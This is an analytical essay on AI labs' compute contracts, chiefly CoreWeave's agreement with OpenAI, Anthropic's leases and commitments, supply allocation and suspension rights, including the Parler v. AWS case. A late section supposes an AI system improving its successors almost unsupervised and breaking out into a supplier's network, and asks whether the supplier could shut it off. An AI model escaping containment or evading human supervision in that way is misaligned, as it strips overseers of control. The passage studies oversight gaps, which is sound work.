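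The last tier is a reservation for fixed dates. AWS sells these as Capacity Blocks, which customers can book up to eight weeks before they start. The price depends on supply and demand at the time of the offer and doesn't change after booking, according to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*. Near the end of the block, AWS warns the customer in time to save its work, then shuts down whatever is still running. Google Cloud also sells dated reservations.

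| Tier | Does the customer have a claim to a machine? | Can the provider give a running machine to someone else? |
|---|---|---|
| Spot | No | Yes, with two minutes' notice at AWS and traditionally about 30 seconds at Google Cloud and Azure |
| On demand | No | No |
| Capacity reservation | Yes, until the reservation ends | No |
| Dated block | Yes, for the booked dates | Only at the end; AWS begins the shutdown 30 or 60 minutes before the booked time runs out |

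These public offerings are too small for a frontier lab. AWS lets a customer hold at most 256 machines across all its Capacity Blocks, or 2,048 chips at the common configuration of eight GPUs per machine. OpenAI's first contract with Amazon covers hundreds of thousands of chips. Labs therefore negotiate their own terms. The public tiers still help labs indirectly, because a supplier that runs short can reclaim spot machines and turn away new on-demand customers before it has to cut anyone's reserved capacity.

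### Exclusive use at CoreWeave

Most cloud customers rent virtual machines, which the provider's software creates and manages. In a bare-metal rental, the customer gets the physical machine and installs its own software. For a lab, the most important software is the scheduler, which assigns jobs to chips and determines which jobs wait.

OpenAI rents from CoreWeave on bare-metal terms. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI defines Reserved Instances as "the exclusive use of a specified amount and type of compute configuration". OpenAI alone is responsible for the software environment it runs on the machines.

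Suppose OpenAI has reserved 10,000 chips from CoreWeave and is using 8,000 to train a model and 2,000 to serve ChatGPT users. When a surge of users arrives, OpenAI's scheduler saves a copy of the half-trained model, called a checkpoint, pauses the training and moves 3,000 chips to ChatGPT. This is preemption too, but OpenAI is interrupting its own work and does not need CoreWeave's approval. If OpenAI leaves 1,000 chips idle overnight, CoreWeave cannot lend them to another customer, because OpenAI has exclusive use of them.

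CoreWeave still owns the hardware and can replace parts of it with equivalent ones, provided the swap causes no delay, does not make the service worse for OpenAI and leaves the agreed technical specifications unchanged. Any change to those specifications requires OpenAI's written consent. If OpenAI refuses, the two companies must meet within 10 days to look for an alternative.

OpenAI may use the machines only for its own business and that of its affiliates, which includes serving their customers. It may not rent them to another company unless CoreWeave agrees, even if it has reserved more than it needs. CoreWeave may measure how much of the capacity is in use, provided the statistics would not reveal OpenAI's data. An acceptable-use policy also restricts what OpenAI may do with the machines, and CoreWeave may suspend service on a short list of grounds.

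The definition gives OpenAI an exclusive right only to reserved machines, not to the CoreWeave chips it can use on demand under the same agreement. The order forms are not public, so outsiders do not know how much of OpenAI's use is reserved and how much is on demand.

### The accounting test for a lease

US accounting rules contain a ready-made test of who controls a rented asset. Under ASC 842, the American standard on leases, a contract contains a lease if it gives the customer control over the use of an identified asset for a period of time, in exchange for payment. The customer has to meet three conditions:

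1. There is an identified asset. The contract can name it, or it can be clear from the circumstances which asset the supplier will use. If the supplier could swap the asset at any time during the term and would profit from doing so, there is no identified asset. A right to swap it for repairs does not matter. Part of a larger asset counts if it is physically separate, like one floor of a building, or if it makes up nearly all of the larger asset's capacity.
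2. The customer gets substantially all the economic benefits from using the asset during the term.
3. The customer has the right to direct how and for what purpose the asset is used.

A reserved cluster like OpenAI's at CoreWeave seems to meet the second and third conditions easily, since OpenAI has exclusive use and picks the jobs. Whether it meets the first depends on the order form. If the chips fill a particular hall, moving tens of thousands of connected machines elsewhere would cost CoreWeave a great deal and gain it little, so its right to substitute hardware would probably not stop the contract from counting as a lease. The contract might not count as one if CoreWeave is allowed to supply equivalent machines from anywhere in its fleet and regularly move OpenAI between them.

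A general spending commitment does not meet the first condition because it does not identify specific machines. If a lab promises to spend $25 billion on any of a cloud company's services, the cloud company decides which machines to use and can change them without asking. The lab must still pay, and accountants call the promise a purchase commitment.

Anthropic has signed large amounts of both kinds. By the end of June 2026, it had about $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments and about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Six months earlier, the figures were $54.6 billion and $50.2 billion. Leases grew more than sixfold and purchase commitments almost fivefold, so Anthropic was adding control over specific assets faster than general promises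 to spend.

The two totals are only a rough guide to control. A lab may schedule every job on a group of machines that still fails the lease test, for example because the supplier can profitably substitute other machines. The lease total also covers more than chips. Under ASC 842, a lease starts only when the supplier makes the asset available, so the $321.4 billion is for assets that Anthropic did not yet control.

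The test also leaves out some of the powers that matter most in a dispute. A contract can be a lease even if it lets the landlord evict a tenant who stops paying. Similarly, a lab may direct every job on a cluster and still lose the cluster if it misses a payment.

### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic Direct, a program in which Anthropic rents from partners instead of cloud companies, gives the lab more control over the chips it rents. Anthropic leases the chips themselves, and it commits to the building before the chips. Global Data Center Hub quotes its stated strategy as "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator [AI chip] investments". The program's first site opened in 2026.

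One of the companies that develop and run the sites is Fluidstack. Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion plan with it for data centers in Texas and New York, custom built for Anthropic's work. Others own and finance the assets:

- Macquarie, an Australian investment group, and GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, will own and pay for a group of new US data centers and collect rent from Anthropic, as Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, reports.
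- Companies set up for this one purpose buy TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, and lease them to Anthropic. Forkast puts the debt behind these chip leases at $71 billion, arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. The chipmaker Broadcom protects the lenders on about $30 billion of it if the chips turn out to be worth less than expected.

These arrangements fit the lease test well. The chips are bought for Anthropic and sit in buildings that serve only Anthropic, which decides what to run on them. But a reserved cluster at Amazon might pass the same test. The larger difference is who owns the assets, because the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have AI products of their own that could use Anthropic's chips, while Macquarie and GIC are investors that mainly want rent from a data center. If a heat wave forces a cut in power and the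 lease has no rule for it, an investor would have no AI product of its own to favor. It can still ask for a higher price when the lease runs out, and the company that operates the site still has physical access to the machines.

In exchange for this independence, Anthropic takes on risks that a cloud company would otherwise carry. Its leases on equipment from Broadcom run for five years, but some of its power and building contracts run for 20, so it will have to refill those buildings with new chips about three times or pay for unused space. Some of the contracts pass fuel costs on to Anthropic without a cap, and Anthropic has guaranteed up to $500 million of one data center company's power contract.

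Anthropic Direct does less to protect Anthropic from a shortage of new chips, because leasing the buildings from an investor does not change Anthropic's priority for the chips that go in them. Many of those chips are TPUs, which Google also needs for its own Gemini models. Anthropic estimates that it will use another $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU compute between 2028 and 2031.

### Who gets the new machines

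Microsoft has given the clearest account of how a hyperscaler divides scarce chips. On its January 2026 earnings call, chief financial officer Amy Hood was asked why Azure was not growing faster. She said Microsoft first covers the growing use of its own applications, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, then supplies its research and product teams, and gives Azure's customers what remains. Azure had grown by 39 percent in the latest quarter, and Hood said growth would have been above 40 percent if all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters had gone to Azure.

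Nadella testified to nearly the reverse, that OpenAI got scarce machines ahead of Microsoft's own AI teams. Both accounts can be true, because he was describing an earlier period, when OpenAI was developing the models that Microsoft planned to build its products on. Giving OpenAI the machines was therefore also an investment in Microsoft's products. By 2026, Microsoft had those products to run, and OpenAI was buying compute from Microsoft's competitors.

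Demand from Microsoft's own products has kept growing. In the quarter that ended in September 2026, the number of Copilot customers using credits under usage-based billing rose by more than 75 percent, and the use of credits for AI agents on GitHub more than doubled (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Microsoft's cloud business still grew faster than before (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Putting its own products first has slowed Azure's growth somewhat, but Microsoft has been adding enough capacity for both to expand.

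Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in 2026 that it expected just over half of that year's investment in machine-learning compute to go to its cloud business. It did not say who would be served first in a shortage. The cloud business also sells access to Gemini, so the figure does not show how much of the compute goes to outside labs such as Anthropic.

Hood was explaining how Microsoft plans for new capacity. She did not say that Microsoft takes machines from customers who have reserved them, and its planners presumably work around large signed reservations. The order matters most to customers who want more than they have reserved. It matters more when deliveries fall behind, because the last group in the queue absorbs the whole shortfall.

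Suppose a supplier expects 1,000 megawatts of new capacity this year and plans to use 400 itself and rent out 600. Only 800 arrive. If the supplier still takes its full 400, its customers get 400 instead of 600. The supplier is short by a fifth overall, but its customers are short by a third. In general, if a fraction *s* of the total fails to arrive and customers were due a share *c* of it, they lose

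s ÷ c

of what they expected, as long as s is no larger than c. Here that is 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or one third. The loss need not fall evenly among them either. If one lab holds a firm reservation for 400 of the 600 megawatts, the supplier can serve it in full and leave the others with nothing.

Anthropic was referring to this kind of treatment when it warned that suppliers could put their own needs first. Forlini notes a related warning in Anthropic's prospectus, that suppliers may "gain insight" into Anthropic's business and its need for compute, and use what they learn to compete with it. Companies list many risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the first warning is weak evidence that Amazon, Google or Microsoft has ever put Anthropic second. Hood's remarks are stronger evidence of how such companies behave because she was describing what Microsoft does, but they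 cover only one supplier, and Azure's customers only as a group.

### How a late delivery moves a customer down the queue

A supplier does not need a preemption clause to put a customer second. It can deliver late:

1. A lab signs a contract for 400 megawatts, due in January. The supplier also needs chips of the same kind for its own products.
2. The chips arrive more slowly than planned, so the supplier cannot fill every hall at once and has to choose which to finish first.
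3. It fills the hall for its own products. The lab's hall opens in July.

When a supplier delivers capacity late, it has not taken a running machine from anyone, and a right to exclusive use does not help the lab because the capacity has not arrived. The lab may also find it hard to learn why it had to wait, because transformers, power connections and chips all run late for ordinary reasons, and an outsider cannot easily tell such delays from a deliberate choice to serve another customer first.

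Payment terms give the supplier some reason to deliver on time. Anthropic owes its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, but Sean points out that the money moves only as they hand the capacity over. A late supplier therefore goes without rent. That may not be enough if the chips can earn more elsewhere. Suppose the rent is *p* per megawatt per year, the contract adds a penalty of *d* for delay, and the supplier could earn *v* by using the chips in another way. Looking only at money, the supplier gains from delay whenever

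v > p + d.

The gap between v and p can be wide. Anthropic earned a little over two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. If a supplier's own AI products did equally well, a megawatt that rents for $10 million a year would bring in about $20 million, before the other costs of running those products. The supplier could also rent the late capacity to other customers for a few months. At the $40 million per megawatt per year that CoreWeave charges on short contracts, 400 megawatts would earn $8 billion in six months, compared with $2 billion from the lab. The real difference would be smaller, because that much extra capacity would lower short-term prices and customers might not want it for those exact months. A supplier that did this openly would also struggle to sign its next long contract. Whether the penalty is large enough to deter suppliers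 from delivering late depends on delivery terms that the companies mostly keep secret.

The hardest part for the lab is finding replacement capacity in time. Anthropic arranges its compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub. With that lead time, a lab that learns in January that its data hall won't open until July cannot get new long-term capacity any sooner, so it can either wait or pay short-term prices.

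Anthropic's accounts show how expensive short-term compute can be. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, almost 30 percent of its $17.0 billion revenue, according to figures reported by Rijo. This spending helped push it into a loss. Anthropic says that demand for its models has consistently exceeded its compute and that it has underestimated its needs in the past. It has not blamed late deliveries, but a lab whose supplier was six months late would be buying in the same short-term market.

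### Moving the work elsewhere

Anthropic protects itself from dependence on any one supplier mainly through its scheduling software, which it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer". The software assigns jobs to chips across several cloud companies and four chip families: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Forlini reports that Anthropic told investors the software took years of significant investment, lowers costs and reduces this dependence.

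Software like this works best for serving customers. Each request to Claude is short and separate from the others, so it can go to any machine that already holds a copy of the model. If Amazon delivers Trainium chips late, Anthropic can send more requests to TPUs.

Training is harder to move. A large training run uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so they need to be on the same fast network and are normally of the same kind. To move the run, the lab has to save a checkpoint, adapt its code to the new chips and find another big enough cluster. Spot machines are a poor substitute, and AWS advises against using them for jobs whose machines depend closely on one another.

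Even for serving customers, each family of chip needs its own low-level code and testing. In September 2025 Anthropic explained why Claude had given worse answers for several weeks. One cause was a faulty setting on its TPU servers, which sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Claude ran on three kinds of hardware, and a mistake on one did not necessarily appear on the others. A lab that moves work between chip types in a hurry has less time to catch such errors.

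The software's greatest limit is that it can only use chips Anthropic already has. If demand exceeds the company's total compute, Anthropic has little idle capacity at Google to cover a shortage at Amazon. It then has to rank its own jobs, and research and training are the obvious ones to cut. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, a little over a quarter of the $8.9 billion that Global Data Center Hub gives for all of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure. Kahn's figure for research computing, $9.7 billion, is larger than that total, so the exact split is uncertain. Both comparisons suggest that research uses most of the compute, and Anthropic could pause some research to keep Claude running.

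Customers might not notice such a shortage, but it would delay the lab's next model, which would benefit a supplier that develops competing models.

If Anthropic moves work away from a supplier, it also still owes the minimum it promised to spend there. If Amazon's chips are available but Anthropic prefers Google's, it may pay for both. The ability to switch is therefore more useful before a lab signs a contract than during a shortage. A lab that can run its models on four families of chip can place its next order with whichever supplier offers the most dependable delivery date, but it has to order a year or more before it needs the machines.

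## When may a provider suspend or end the service?

The best public evidence of when a provider may cut off a lab's service is CoreWeave's master services agreement with OpenAI, signed in May 2025. The agreement allows CoreWeave to cut OpenAI off on very few grounds, which do not include misuse of the machines.

The agreement may not cover everything OpenAI rents from CoreWeave. CoreWeave (2025) announced deals with OpenAI in March, May and September 2025, and the March deal accounted for more than half of their combined maximum value. CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026), a loan document, ties OpenAI's first order form to a separate master agreement dated March 7, 2025. The May agreement has a clause that replaces earlier agreements on the same subject, but CoreWeave and its lenders still treated the March agreement as in force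 at the end of December. The March agreement may have different rules on suspension.

CoreWeave also blacked out parts of the May agreement and left out the exhibits, saying the missing information is not material and is of a kind it keeps private. Readers cannot see how long each side has to repair a breach, how much either can claim in damages, or how long service continues after termination. An order form overrides the master agreement where they conflict, so even a clear rule in the published text may have an unpublished exception.

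### The grounds for suspension

Section 2(d) forbids CoreWeave to suspend OpenAI's service for any reason outside a closed list. Together with section 11(a), on payment, it allows suspension in these cases:

- A law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction expressly requires it.
- A regulator with authority over CoreWeave makes a legally binding demand.
- The two companies have agreed on a planned outage, for example for maintenance.
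- A force majeure event, such as a natural disaster or war, prevents CoreWeave from providing the service.
- OpenAI has not paid fees that it accepts it owes, and a blacked-out number of days has passed since CoreWeave told it so.
- OpenAI asks for the suspension under the security standards.

CoreWeave may not suspend the service on an official's informal request alone. When it receives a binding order, it must tell OpenAI at once unless the law forbids it. CoreWeave must also help OpenAI challenge an order from a court or law enforcement if OpenAI wants to. Any suspension must be as short as possible. OpenAI does not pay for the service it misses unless its own breach of the agreement was the only cause of the government's order.

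CoreWeave may suspend service for nonpayment, but not over an invoice that OpenAI disputes in good faith. It has to negotiate or sue over those invoices instead. OpenAI must pay the bills it accepts in full, without deducting money it thinks CoreWeave owes it.

CoreWeave may also have to wait a long time for a payment to fall due. The loan document compares the amounts billed in months 1 to 3 with the cash projected for months 13 to 15, on a "net 360 basis". This suggests that OpenAI pays its bills under the March agreement about a year after receiving them. If the order forms under the May agreement are similar, CoreWeave could provide service for about a year before a missed payment allowed it to suspend any of it. OpenAI must warn CoreWeave if it expects to be unable to pay within the next four months. CoreWeave blacked out the next sentence, which may set out what happens after such a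 warning.

Section 13(c) lets CoreWeave claim force majeure only if the event is unforeseeable and outside its control, its negligence did not cause the event, and it has no reasonable way around it. CoreWeave must notify OpenAI within 24 hours and keep providing whatever service it can. If the interruption lasts 30 days in a row, OpenAI may cancel the affected order form and get back any unused prepayments, but CoreWeave has no matching right to cancel.

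A power outage can count as force majeure. If a heat wave forced CoreWeave to cut power to part of a building, OpenAI could argue that CoreWeave could have kept serving OpenAI by cutting off another customer instead. CoreWeave could answer that the agreement has no rule for allocating power during a shortage. The published text does not settle which argument would prevail.

### What CoreWeave may look at

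A supplier cannot police its customers without knowing what they are doing, and section 4(a) largely prevents CoreWeave from finding out. CoreWeave may not access or use anything OpenAI uploads, creates or stores on the machines, a description broad enough to cover training data, the trained model and users' conversations. The exception is access that the law requires, and CoreWeave must first give OpenAI written notice. Under section 4(d), CoreWeave has neither the duty nor the right to check the data for material subject to special legal rules.

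CoreWeave must monitor its own systems for break-ins and other suspicious activity. The usage statistics it is allowed to collect might show that 10,000 chips have run at full load for six weeks, but it could not inspect the workload to learn what OpenAI was training. CoreWeave would more likely learn of dangerous use from a journalist, a worried OpenAI employee or a public authority.

### Misuse gives CoreWeave a claim for money

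OpenAI must follow a version of CoreWeave's acceptable-use policy attached to the agreement. CoreWeave has not published that attached version. The public version, CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021), is broad. It is "not exhaustive", and it lets CoreWeave decide which uses it covers and take "remedial action" against them.

The consequences of breaking the use policy are much milder for OpenAI. Section 3(a) lists the documents whose serious violation counts as a material breach of the agreement, including the maintenance policy and the technical documentation. The list omits the use policy, although the sentence before it mentions that policy. This is very unlikely to be an oversight, because Section 9(c) makes an indemnity CoreWeave's "sole remedy" if OpenAI uses the service unlawfully or breaks the use policy. CoreWeave may not terminate the agreement or the order form for such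 use.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, in this case CoreWeave's losses from third-party claims. Suppose criminals use an OpenAI model running on CoreWeave's machines to attack a hospital, and the hospital sues CoreWeave for $50 million. If the indemnity applies, OpenAI takes over the defense and pays any settlement it approves or damages the court awards. CoreWeave blacked out the list of claims the indemnity covers, but the liability section mentions unlawful use and breaches of the use policy among them. The same section exempts that indemnity from the cap on damages, so OpenAI's bill could be very large.

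The indemnity helps CoreWeave only if someone sues the company, so it is no help when a use is dangerous but has not yet hurt anyone.

CoreWeave can still terminate the agreement for other reasons, such as unpaid bills or OpenAI's serious violation of the technical documentation. The parties could dispute a termination if OpenAI's conduct breaks both the use policy and another rule. OpenAI would argue that CoreWeave was really terminating over the misuse, and a court would have to decide.

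The missing exhibits add another uncertainty because they take priority over the agreement's main text, and one of them is the use policy. If the attached version of the policy reserves the same right to "remedial action" as the public one, it conflicts with section 9(c). OpenAI would have the better argument, since section 9(c) applies regardless of anything to the contrary elsewhere in the agreement.

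### Ending the agreement

Under section 10(b), either company may terminate if the other enters bankruptcy or a similar proceeding, or commits a material breach and does not fix it in time. A company that has started fixing a breach and is doing its best may get extra time, but not for a missed payment. The published text does not let either company leave without a reason, whereas SpaceX and Anthropic can eventually do so on 90 days' notice. However, one sentence of section 10(b) is fully redacted and could add another way to terminate.

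If CoreWeave ends the agreement because of a breach by OpenAI, sections 10(d) and 10(e) still keep the machines running for a while:

1. CoreWeave gives written notice of the breach, and OpenAI has a number of days to repair it.
2. If OpenAI fails to do so, CoreWeave terminates.
3. CoreWeave continues the service for a transition period with a fixed minimum and maximum length. It must announce the last day at least two weeks ahead. OpenAI pays in cash and cannot refuse the service to avoid the bill, though it can ask for a shorter transition.
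4. CoreWeave removes OpenAI's technology and may then sell the machines or rent them to someone else. Whatever it earns this way reduces what OpenAI owes. If OpenAI thinks CoreWeave is not trying hard enough to find a new customer, the two chief executives have to agree on how much effort is required.

If the repair period lasts *c* days and the shortest transition lasts *t* days, CoreWeave cannot use termination to shut down the machines sooner than

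c + t

days after its notice, unless OpenAI agrees to a shorter transition. With 30 days for repairs and a 90-day transition, OpenAI would have four months to move its work. With 5 and 14 days, it would have less than three weeks. The published agreement is consistent with either, and a lab that normally arranges compute a year or more ahead would struggle with both.

Nonpayment is riskier for OpenAI. CoreWeave can suspend the service without terminating anything, and if it terminates for nonpayment, it must continue the service only if a blacked-out condition is met. The condition may be that OpenAI pays in advance, but that is a guess.

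### Who the supplier is can change

The other party to the contract may also change during the term. Under Section 13(g), each side needs the other's consent to transfer the agreement, except to an affiliate or in a merger or sale of nearly the whole business. CoreWeave has already transferred the March agreement, as it applies to the first order form, to a subsidiary it uses for borrowing.

OpenAI seems to have some say if another company takes over CoreWeave. Under section 13(g), OpenAI may not unreasonably withhold its consent to a "change of Control", but the passage just before this is blacked out. The published text does not show when CoreWeave needs this consent, or whether OpenAI could reasonably refuse a buyer that competes with it.

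CoreWeave's lenders can also restrict changes to the terms. Under the loan document, CoreWeave's borrowing subsidiaries may not change important contracts in ways that seriously harm the lenders. Other significant changes need the consent of the banks that arranged the loan, Morgan Stanley and MUFG, as long as each still holds more than half of its original share. The March agreement almost certainly counts as an important contract, since OpenAI's payments under it support the loan, so OpenAI and CoreWeave probably cannot change its suspension rules on their own.

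### Meta's agreement with CoreWeave

Meta accepted weaker protection on most points in its December 2023 agreement with CoreWeave. The agreement still matters because CoreWeave's April 2026 filing describes a new Meta order under it that runs until December 2032.

| Point | OpenAI, May 2025 | Meta, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Closed list, with no general security ground | At CoreWeave's "sole discretion" for emergency maintenance, network security or a government demand |
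| Missed payments | Suspension only over undisputed fees, after notice and time to pay | Suspension also for late payment or outdated billing details; repeated nonpayment allows termination with no time to repair |
| Access to the customer's data | Only where the law requires it | Where the law requires it or the service needs it; a separate clause allows access to "information" for security and fraud checks |
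| Breach of the use policy | Indemnity, no termination | A breach, and grounds for termination if it is material and Meta does not repair it |
| After CoreWeave terminates | Service continues for a transition period | No transition period; Meta owes all remaining fees, minus what CoreWeave earns from the machines |
| Force majeure | Customer stops paying for missing service at once and may cancel the order after 30 days | Customer stops paying, and may leave, only after blacked-out periods |
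| Takeover by a competitor | Consent right of unclear scope | The other side may terminate |

Meta has the clearer right on takeovers. If a direct competitor of Meta buys CoreWeave, Meta can leave.

Meta's agreement refers to the use policy on CoreWeave's website and attaches a copy of the current version, which suggests that CoreWeave can change Meta's rules by editing the page. OpenAI's agreement refers only to the attached policy, so CoreWeave would presumably need OpenAI's consent to change it.

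The gap may have arisen partly because Meta runs large data centers of its own and could survive losing CoreWeave. OpenAI, as a renter, had more reason to insist on continuous service. General bargaining power does not explain the gap, since Meta is far richer than OpenAI. CoreWeave's own needs may also have changed between 2023 and 2025.

### An ordinary customer's position

Most cloud customers accept the provider's standard terms. The AWS customer agreement, updated in June (AWS, 2026), allows the company to suspend an account immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk, could harm other customers or could expose AWS or anyone else to liability. AWS may also suspend an account for a material breach or a missed payment. The customer still owes any charges that arise during the suspension.

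AWS may also end the agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice, or immediately to comply with government "requests", whereas CoreWeave needs a binding demand before it can suspend OpenAI. AWS can change the terms by posting a new version on its website. Neither side can claim lost profits from the other, and a customer can usually recover no more than it paid for the affected services in the previous 12 months. The restrictions on reading customers' data are much closer to those in OpenAI's contract. AWS may look at a customer's content only to provide the service or to comply with the law.

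Newer suppliers can be stricter. The *Acceptable use policy* of Nebius, a neocloud, allows the company to suspend a customer or delete the customer's content without notice for illegal, harmful or fraudulent activity.

A startup training a model on rented chips normally gets AWS's public terms. OpenAI and Anthropic have their own contracts, so the public terms do not show how easily Amazon could cut them off.

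In January 2021 AWS used its suspension right against Parler, a social network with 15 million accounts that removed as few posts as possible. AWS had been complaining about posts that encouraged violence. On January 9, three days after supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol, AWS told Parler it would suspend all services the next night. Parler went offline and sued on the morning of January 11, asking the court to order AWS to restore service while the case continued.

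In *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc* (2021), Parler argued that AWS had to give it 30 days to fix any material breach. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington rejected this argument because the next clause of the contract let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend, and AWS could suspend for any breach. Parler had not denied that some posts broke AWS's rules, and it admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. AWS insisted that it had only suspended the account, but the court thought the distinction did not matter at that stage because AWS could suspend or terminate on the same grounds.

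Parler told Judge Barbara Rothstein that it faced "extinction" because of the shutdown, which can count as harm that money cannot repair. But Parler had conceded that damages could compensate for much of the harm, which weakened its case for an emergency order. Rothstein also rejected any suggestion that the public interest favored making AWS host the violent posts.

The ruling is a limited precedent. Rothstein decided only whether to restore the service temporarily and did not resolve Parler's underlying claims. AWS has also softened the clause since then. It can now terminate immediately over a customer's breach only if the breach is material and the customer cannot fix it or has not fixed it within 30 days of the suspension. A customer in Parler's position today might keep its contract for another month, but AWS could still suspend its service at once.

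Parler would have had a much better case against AWS under OpenAI's terms with CoreWeave. AWS could not have suspended or terminated the service for a breach of its use policy, and the indemnity would not have helped AWS until someone sued it.

### A dangerous but legal use

Suppose CoreWeave's managers read a credible report that OpenAI is using one of its reserved clusters to let an AI system improve its own successors with almost no human supervision. They believe this could end in disaster. No law forbids it, OpenAI has paid every bill, and the May agreement governs the cluster.

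CoreWeave can ask OpenAI what is happening, but nothing in the published text requires OpenAI to open its systems for inspection. CoreWeave cannot check for itself because section 4(a) bars it from accessing the data. Its statistics might confirm that the cluster is busy, but that is already known.

Even if CoreWeave's use policy forbids dangerous experiments, the company's only remedy for a violation is the indemnity, and no third party has brought a claim for it to cover. If CoreWeave found a material breach elsewhere, it would still have to give OpenAI time to fix it and then provide the service through the transition period, while the experiment continued.

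CoreWeave could also go to the authorities. A court order or a binding demand from its regulator would allow CoreWeave to suspend the service, but the experiment in this example is legal, so an agency may have no power to make such a demand. The agreement also requires CoreWeave to keep OpenAI's confidential information secret, including what it learns by observation, unless the law compels disclosure. The cap on damages does not apply to a breach of this duty. CoreWeave could safely hand over the press report, but volunteering confidential details about the cluster would be risky unless a whistleblower law or another legal rule protected the disclosure.

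CoreWeave could not rely on force majeure, because fear of what a customer might do does not prevent it from providing the service. It also could not make up a need for urgent maintenance, because planned outages need OpenAI's agreement or must follow the maintenance rules.

CoreWeave would have a stronger case for suspending service if the AI system broke out of OpenAI's machines and into CoreWeave's network. Its agreement with OpenAI makes CoreWeave mainly responsible for handling security incidents in its own systems, and after an incident it must take "all appropriate steps to minimize harm", in consultation with OpenAI. CoreWeave could argue that disconnecting the cluster was such a step. OpenAI could reply that section 2(d) allows suspension only on the listed grounds, which don't include this kind of emergency. Meta's agreement avoids the problem by letting CoreWeave suspend service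 to protect its network.

CoreWeave's remaining option is to refuse new business. The published text does not require it to sign another order form, although existing order forms may give OpenAI options to take more capacity. A refusal would affect OpenAI's future plans but not the cluster already running.

### If CoreWeave pulls the plug anyway

The contract cannot physically stop CoreWeave from suspending OpenAI's service. CoreWeave's staff have access to the data center and could cut the power within minutes. OpenAI could then respond in several ways.

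OpenAI could ask a New York court to order CoreWeave to restore the service, since the agreement sends all disputes there. It would have a much stronger contract claim than Parler did, because CoreWeave would have broken an express promise. Its case for irreparable harm might be weaker, because it has other suppliers and CoreWeave could argue that money would cover the loss. Rothstein gave weight to public safety in Parler's case, and another judge might refuse to order a dangerous system switched back on even if CoreWeave had no right to switch it off. CoreWeave could then still owe damages, even though it had succeeded in stopping the experiment.

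The size of those damages depends partly on why CoreWeave acted. Section 8 normally caps each side's liability at a blacked-out amount and excludes lost revenue, but neither limit covers "willful misconduct". New York's highest court has read similar wording more narrowly than its ordinary meaning, which would include a deliberate shutdown. In Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes (1994), it held that a company that deliberately broke a contract for its own economic benefit had not committed the "willful acts" needed to lift a limit on damages, because the exception required an intent to harm the other side. CoreWeave could argue that it meant to prevent harm, so the cap should apply. OpenAI would point out that its contract uses different words and that CoreWeave knew how much damage the shutdown would do.

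OpenAI could also give notice of a material breach, then terminate the contract if CoreWeave did not restore the service within the repair period. CoreWeave would lose one of its main customers and would have to convince the others that they could trust its promises of continuous service.

CoreWeave's lenders would quickly notice a shutdown. Under the loan tied to the March agreement, the amounts the borrowers bill or receive over the latest three months must come to at least 85 percent of the projected cash flow. If CoreWeave shut down all the machines behind that loan and stopped billing for them, it would fall below the minimum after roughly two weeks, which is about 15 percent of the three months, unless it put in more of its own money. The loan limits how often it may do that. The machines in this example are under the May agreement and may have different financing, but any lender that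 relies on OpenAI's payments has a reason to oppose a shutdown.

### Protection from coercion, or the loss of a check

A lab has good reasons to demand a contract that bars the supplier from cutting off service for misuse. Use policies are vague, and the supplier normally decides what they mean. If CoreWeave could suspend OpenAI whenever it judged a use improper, it could threaten to do so during a dispute over price. This is a severe form of the hold-up problem that Grossman and Hart described, because a few days offline could cost OpenAI more than almost any concession CoreWeave might ask for. A supplier could also use a safety complaint to help a rival lab or to satisfy an angry politician. Because CoreWeave cannot see what runs on its machines, it would often have to act on rumors.

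The same ban removes a private check on OpenAI. CoreWeave is one of the few outside organizations that could stop a large AI system within minutes, but it has promised not to do so on its own judgment, even if OpenAI breaks the law. Until a court or regulator intervenes, the decision stays with OpenAI, which has the most to gain from continuing. Meta's agreement shows that a supplier can keep more of this power and still sign a very large customer.

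Losing the provider's right to suspend service for safety reasons probably removes only a weak check. A supplier that depends on a lab's payments and has borrowed against them will rarely cut off the lab's service over safety, whatever its contract allows. AWS could drop Parler at little cost, but CoreWeave could not do the same with OpenAI. The right might still have had some value even if CoreWeave seldom used it, because OpenAI would have had to answer CoreWeave's questions more seriously.

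As a middle course, CoreWeave and OpenAI could have allowed a suspension of a day or two when an independent expert confirmed an immediate danger to life, with compensation for OpenAI if the expert turned out to be wrong. That would have given CoreWeave little leverage in an argument over price. OpenAI accepted a similar idea in its October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, which left an independent panel to decide whether AGI had been reached. The published CoreWeave agreement has no such provision for safety.

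## What does Anthropic owe for capacity it does not use?

Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion in total, according to its prospectus. It owes these minimums "regardless of actual usage", a phrase Zinner (2026) quotes from the prospectus in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

### The three minimums

The Google minimum is $121.3 billion, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The original *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week earlier, put it at about $114.5 billion. Sean notes that the two companies kept amending their contract through October, so the increase probably reflects a late change to the deal rather than a correction.

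An earlier press report put Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud at $200 billion over five years. Zinner points out that the filing does not show whether the two figures cover the same agreements, so the report was not necessarily wrong.

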